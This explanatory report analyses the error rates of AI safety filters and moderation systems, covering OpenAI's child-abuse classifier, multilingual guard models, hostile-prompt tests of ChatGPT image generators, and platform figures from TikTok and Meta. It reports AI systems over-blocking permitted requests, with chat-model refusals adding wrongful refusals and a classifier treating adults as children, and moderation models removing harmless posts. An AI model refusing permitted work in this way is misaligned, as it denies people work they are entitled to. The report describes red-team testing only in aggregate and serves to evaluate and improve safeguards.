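Newsroom America reports results from two early partners. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are not directly comparable, because fal's covers only high-confidence flags and invideo AI's measures bans rather than confirmed abuse material.

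The results by race are much less even. The classifier caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black, 38.7%, was two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. Even with only 100 images in each group, the smallest gap, 23 points, would be nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it unless the test contained very few images with that tag.

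According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card lists other weaknesses. The classifier is less accurate on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Its precision on real traffic can also differ greatly from its precision on a prepared test set. The card includes a call for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, is not a disinterested source, because it integrated the classifier into one of its products at launch.

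Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card but called the racial gap a serious concern. They write that if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They add that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes it harder to tell whether skin tone or something else about the images causes the misses.

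No other developer of such classifiers publishes a comparable card, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's image database, may have quite different gaps.

The results in the card and the 2024 audit may reflect the same tendency. If a filter gives lower scores to pictures of people with darker skin regardless of what they show, it will raise fewer false alarms about those pictures and miss more of the harmful ones. But the filters and their tasks differ, so the link is only possible.

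### Does more data help?

More training data can reduce unequal errors without lowering overall accuracy. OpenAI's paired sentences improved hate detection as a whole, and models trained on enough harmless examples handle swearing well. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* also reports that tuning a model on a wider range of dialects made it fairer on African American English without causing major errors on other text. However, the tuned model, like the ordinary GPT-4o mini, still missed joy in African American English at least 3.5 times as often as in other text.

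The quality of the extra data matters more than the amount. Markov and colleagues' model got worse when they added synthetic examples that they hadn't carefully checked and that outnumbered their existing labelled examples two to one.

PolyGuard's results in Arabic and Hindi show that including a language in the training data isn't enough either. Developers of multilingual guards rely heavily on machine translations of English examples, which may not resemble how people actually write, especially in another alphabet. Native speakers can write and label better examples, but this is slow and expensive. Telling raters which dialect they are probably reading is a much cheaper improvement.

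Companies have fewer ways to get better data on child abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI depends on collections that authorised organisations hold.

### Can separate thresholds equalise the errors?

A separate threshold for each group works well if the filter ranks content correctly within each group but scores everything from one group too high. Suppose a filter adds 0.2 to the score of every post in a dialect, whether harmful or not. Raising the threshold by 0.2 for that dialect would cancel the error without reducing accuracy.

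If a filter can't rank harmful posts above harmless ones, changing its threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The least accurate filter in Sabadin and colleagues' test was a word list. When the team enlarged it, it flagged 70% of harmless English statements instead of 53% and missed 46% of hate instead of 61%, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

The table estimates how separate thresholds could affect PolyGuard's performance. The estimates assume that the scores for hateful and harmless statements follow bell curves of equal width. This is a simplification, but it predicts PolyGuard's measured recall at its normal threshold to within five percentage points in all three languages.

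| Language | AUROC | Recall if the filter flags 10% of harmless statements | Harmless statements flagged if recall is 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 62% | 10% |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 17% | 50% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.54 | 13% | 57% |

An operator who equalised false positive rates at 10% would leave Hindi speakers with almost no protection. Equalising recall at 62% instead would wrongly flag more than half of the harmless Hindi statements. In a service with equal numbers of harmless English and Hindi statements, this would raise the overall false positive rate from 10% to about 33%. Raising the English threshold until recall there also fell to 13% would achieve equality but help nobody.

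Separate thresholds also require the filter to identify which group a post belongs to. Software can identify most languages easily, but it would have to guess a writer's dialect or a child's race, and with each wrong guess it would apply the wrong threshold. Many people would also object to a company guessing their race to moderate their posts.

### Auditing filters by group

An overall score can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 10% of the images in a test are tagged "Black", and a classifier catches 61.3% of those and 87% of the rest. Its overall recall is 84%, only slightly below the 87% for the rest.

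Measuring a filter's error rate separately for each group reveals such gaps without reducing its accuracy, but it requires many labelled examples. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test items per language, chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured error rates. To detect a language with an error rate ten points higher than the others, a tester needs about 200 items per language. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. The tester needs that many harmful items and that many harmless ones.

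Once operators know where a filter is weak, they can send that kind of content to human reviewers, as Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* recommends. This works well for wrongful flags, because the filter has already picked out the posts to review. Missed harm is harder to catch, because reviewers see it only if the operator lowers the threshold for human review or has people check a sample of what the filter let through.

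## How often do filters fail in real use?

Outsiders can rarely count a filter's mistakes, because they would need a random sample of everything users post or request. Most public evidence comes from companies' tests of their own products, the error rates that the European Union requires large platforms to publish, and appeals.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5 on hostile prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 with two models, Sunburst and Flare. The product can refuse a request, block it after checking the text and any uploaded pictures, or withhold the finished picture.

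To test the whole system, OpenAI used prompts written to produce violating pictures. Each prompt had one of three outcomes.

| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe pictures than its predecessor, but neither model's improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI's significance test uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes, and there were few. For sexual content, the published percentages are consistent with four unsafe pictures from 193 prompts for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. Even if Sunburst fixed three failures and added none, the probability of three changes in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

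Both new models produced significantly more safe pictures, and the filters blocked significantly fewer requests. The clearest change was therefore in how the generator responded to hostile prompts.

### How much did the filters stop in each category?

The results by category allow a rough estimate of how well the filters worked:

share stopped = blocked ÷ (blocked + shown)

The table gives this share for Sunburst.

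| Category | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political content | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The perfect score for extremism is weak evidence because it seems to come from only six blocked requests among 39 prompts. The low score for wrongdoing, which covers violent and non-violent offences, is consistent with 25 blocked requests and seven unsafe pictures. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 60% to 90%, which is still clearly below the share for sexual content. The wrongdoing score may be low because a diagram explaining how to commit a crime can look much like any other diagram.

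The share stopped equals recall only if every blocked request would have produced a violating picture, which can't be checked when the system refuses a request before drawing anything. If ten of the 25 blocked wrongdoing requests would have produced harmless pictures, the filters stopped 15 of 22 unsafe pictures, or 68%. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's automated grader flagged every unsafe picture the system showed, but OpenAI warns that the grader's labels may be wrong.

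OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 avoided the problem of missing pictures. OpenAI collected pictures generated from hostile prompts, had a grader judge them ten times, and worked out which violating pictures each filter would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before generating a picture.

| Mode | Pictures that violated the policy | Recall of all filters together | Violating pictures missed, as a share of all pictures |
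|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 96.1% | 0.9% |
| Thinking | 6.7% | 87.5% | 0.8% |

The last column follows from the other two:

share of all pictures missed = share that violate × (1 − recall)

For the standard mode, that is 0.22 × 0.039, or about 0.9%. In thinking mode, the filters missed about three times as large a share of violating pictures, yet the overall rate was almost the same. OpenAI explains that thinking mode tends to turn a hostile request into a safe picture, so fewer violating pictures reached the filters. The ones that did were probably harder to recognise. A low rate of unsafe pictures can therefore come from a generator that produces few of them, as well as from a good filter.

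The two tests also gave different results for the same product. In April, Images 2.0 let through 27 unsafe pictures out of 3,112, or 0.87%. In September, the rate was 1.64%. The prompts, the grading or the filter settings must have differed between the tests. This gap is larger than the September gap between Images 2.0 and either new model, so comparing figures from separate system cards can be misleading.

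### Why the test gives no rate for ordinary traffic

*Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published when OpenAI released the next version in November, put use of the company's image tools at 4 billion pictures a week. Applying Sunburst's 1.09% to all of them would give about 44 million unsafe pictures a week. That is almost certainly far too high, because OpenAI chose test prompts meant to cause violations, while most people ask for things like birthday cards and logos.

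A better estimate would need the share of requests that resemble the test prompts. If that share were one in 10,000, an invented figure, and each request produced one picture, there would be 400,000 hostile requests a week and about 4,400 unsafe pictures. At one in 1,000, there would be about 44,000 unsafe pictures. Ordinary requests would add some accidental violations, which a test with only hostile prompts can't measure.

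Determined users also evade filters, and testing with a fixed set of prompts does not measure how often they succeed. The results also may not apply to Images 2.6, which has a separate system card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

### What extra refusals cost

A system can reduce unsafe output by refusing more requests, so its safety score should be paired with a measure of over-blocking. OpenAI published both measures in its March 2025 addendum on 4o image generation, an earlier generator. It compared the filters alone with the filters plus the chat model's own refusals. In the table, "safe" is the share of cases where the system produced nothing that violated the policy. "Not over-refused" is the share where it did not refuse an acceptable request.

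| Test prompts | Safe: filters only | Safe: with refusals | Not over-refused: filters only | Not over-refused: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people trying to defeat the safeguards | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically from the policy | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Based on real-world use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the automatically generated prompts, adding refusals cut unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. If both percentages are shares of all the prompts, that is six fewer unsafe results and 69 more wrongful refusals per 1,000 prompts. The change is worthwhile only if one unsafe picture is worse than about eleven wrongful refusals, which is obviously true of a picture that sexualises a child but probably not of a film poster that is slightly too bloody.

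Wrongful refusals were much less of a problem on prompts based on real-world use, where refusals prevented three unsafe results per 1,000 and added three wrongful refusals. Presumably, most of these requests were not borderline under the policy, so the chat model was unlikely to refuse them by mistake. The hostile tests are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a wrongful refusal.

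The real-world prompts had the highest unsafe share of the three sets, at about 7%. OpenAI drew them from across its safety categories, so they probably over-represent sensitive requests, and the figure does not mean that 7% of all pictures were unsafe. The real-world prompts were also text only, whereas some of the automatically generated conversations included uploaded pictures.

Over-blocking can also result from a deliberate choice about which mistake is worse. When 4o image generation launched, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photographs of children. A classifier sorted uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and pictures with no realistic person, and OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test of nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults, and one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. Users could therefore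 have been refused edits to photographs of young-looking adults. The test contained more children than adults, so a larger share of "child" labels would be wrong among uploads that mostly show adults.

OpenAI was trying to refuse less at the time. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by the company's head of model behaviour, describes a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm. OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures in its older DALL·E generators. The new policy allowed pictures of adult public figures who hadn't opted out, and hateful symbols in educational or critical settings. But OpenAI also started refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

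### More recent evidence of over-blocking

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how often the filters wrongly refuse requests. The share of safe pictures doesn't measure this, because the test included no ordinary, acceptable requests that the filters could block by mistake. Sunburst could wrongly refuse honest users more or less often than Images 2.0 without any change in the published results.

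Users' complaints fill only a little of this gap. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking the company's gpt-image-2 model for six pictures and getting only a message that the safety system had rejected the request. The developer had chosen the "low" moderation setting and says that ChatGPT always accepts such requests. According to the thread, a request can also return fewer pictures than the user asked for, without explanation. In that case, the user may not realise that a filter has acted.

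One developer's experience does not establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that two products built on the same generator can over-block at different rates, since a company can attach different filters or settings to each. A rate measured in ChatGPT may therefore be wrong for an app that uses the same model through OpenAI's developer service.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

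The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The largest platforms must report twice a year.

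Maynard has combined the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025 in an online dashboard. The reports share a format with fields for accuracy, precision and recall, separated by service and language, but companies fill it in differently. Google, for example, divides its results for each service into several parts, such as advertisements and ordinary content. The dashboard treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, so an apparent error rate of zero may be a missing figure.

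It can also be unclear which service a figure covers. In its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which both predate the common format, Meta warns that it could not always produce figures for one service alone.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025. Automated systems removed 93.8% of them without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate. If that share applies to all the automated removals, about 2.5 million were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

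The meaning of the 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If staff rechecked a random sample, the figure estimates precision. If TikTok counted a decision as wrong only after a successful appeal, the figure would be too high, because many people don't appeal. Neither method would measure recall, because the removals don't include posts that the filters missed.

The figure also depends on what TikTok counts. Its total for the second half of 2025 includes comments for the first time, along with advertisements and product listings. For the first half of the year, TikTok (2025) counted 27.8 million items that violated its Community Guidelines. The new types of content probably explain more of the fourfold increase than worse behaviour or better detection do.

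Including comments in the average could hide a much higher error rate for videos. Suppose a quarter of automated removals are videos, with an accuracy of 92%, and the rest are comments, with an accuracy of 99.5%. The average accuracy would be 97.6%, but about one in twelve of the removed videos would have been acceptable, so the average would be of little use to someone who earns money from videos.

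TikTok has also reduced the number of people who could catch such mistakes. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) lists 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. With fewer moderators, it has less capacity to check difficult cases, though this does not necessarily lead to more errors.

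### What appeals reveal

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved.

This does not mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, since people appeal when they believe the platform made a mistake, and only the most determined take a dispute to an outside body. The decisions may also have come from human moderators rather than filters. According to its *Transparency Report*, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts complaints about removed posts, suspended accounts and harmful posts that a platform left up, so its reversals can concern false positives or false negatives.

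Some reversals do not involve a judgement about the content. According to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, more than three quarters of the Centre's decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against the platform. That share includes cases where the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never sent the content. A platform could therefore lower its reversal rate by sending the content more often, without changing its filters.

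A company can't measure its filter's overall error rate from appeals, but it can use them to find specific faults. For example, a cluster of appeals over the Colombian police cartoon pointed to one wrong entry in Meta's image bank.

### Meta's own measure of mistakes

Meta also publishes a worldwide figure for mistakes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of the content the company has acted on and calculate the share that actually violated the rules. Two people may review an item, and a third decides if they disagree. The sample represents most enforcement on Facebook and Instagram and includes both human and automated decisions.

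In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision at the end of June 2026 was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. This is compatible with the statement in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that the company removed less than 0.1% of content incorrectly, because that figure is a share of all content. Meta removed less than 1% of content. If it removed 1%, and 9% of those removals were wrong, the mistakes would be 0.09% of all content.

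Small percentages can still affect many people. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts and other items per quarter, and 0.09% of 100 billion is 90 million. A quarterly average can also hide a sudden failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Meta reports missed content as prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so a change in measurement may explain part of the drop.

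Prevalence also depends on what people post, so it is not a miss rate either. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by 0.05 percentage points over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events. If people posted more violent content, Meta's filters could have caught the same share of it as before and still left more of it up.

### Does AI moderation make fewer mistakes than people?

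In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

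The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says language models had taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle. Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. One insider said the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts and that oversight was too weak for such a fast rollout.

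*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees gave The Guardian a similar account in November. They said that the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down acceptable posts. Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

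Both accounts could be true. If a system makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but handles twice as many decisions, total mistakes rise by 74%. The 13% is also an average, so if the 60% improvement on sexual solicitation comes from a comparable test, the systems must have improved by less than 13% elsewhere, and may have got worse in some areas or languages. The tests also don't measure how long a wrongly suspended user waits for help.

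Meta's 13% reduction in mistakes is hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are wrong about 100. If an AI system makes 87 mistakes and finds 990 violations instead of 900, precision rises from 90% to 92%, but about one in twelve removals is still a mistake. If the human reviewers had made only ten mistakes, the same 13% reduction would mean one or two fewer.

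A filter's measured failure rate also depends on which answers the test counts as correct. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from past human decisions. If reviewers regularly misread a dialect, the models may learn to do the same, and a test scored against similar reviewers' labels would not reveal the problem.

The employees' accounts have the opposite weakness, because staff see the cases that go wrong, some may fear for their jobs, and the reports give no error rate to compare with Meta's. The accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes happen and are hard to correct, but not that the AI systems make more mistakes than people did. Meta has a financial interest in the change, which the Financial Times expects to save it billions a year, though the company says its motive is quality. Publishing the test results by language and type of content would do more to settle the disagreement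 than publishing another average.

### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

OpenAI's 1.09%, TikTok's 2.4% and Meta's 9% measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's figure is the share of hostile prompts that produced an unsafe picture. TikTok's is the share of automated decisions that were wrong, and Meta's is the share of its actions that were wrong, including actions by people.

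The choice of denominator alone can change an error rate enormously. Suppose a platform has 100 million posts, of which 1.22 million break the rules. Its filter removes one million posts, 976,000 correctly and 24,000 wrongly. Users appeal a fifth of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, for a total of 14,560 appeals. The platform decides every appeal correctly, so it restores 4,800 posts.

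| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | 24,000 ÷ 100 million | 0.02% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 4,800 ÷ 1 million | 0.5% |
| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 24,000 ÷ 1 million | 2.4% |
| Missed violations as a share of violations | 244,000 ÷ 1.22 million | 20% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 4,800 ÷ 14,560 | 33% |

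All five results describe the same filter in the same period, yet a company could publish the first to look good and a critic could quote the last.

Samples also differ. OpenAI tests with deliberately hostile prompts, Meta samples its own enforcement, and independent appeal bodies see only the disputes that users bring to them. OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier reports results from a prepared test separately from results in live use. Platforms also differ in the languages their moderators speak. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish comparison of eight platforms' reports, found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. Such platforms may struggle to check their filters' decisions in Danish at all.

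Finally, each company judges its filters against its own rules. A platform that removes only blatant violations can have high precision while leaving up many posts that another platform would remove. How reviewers apply the rules also affects the results. Meta reported an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which it attributed to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. To compare two platforms' filters fairly, someone would have to run both on the same random sample of posts, with one policy and one set of labels.
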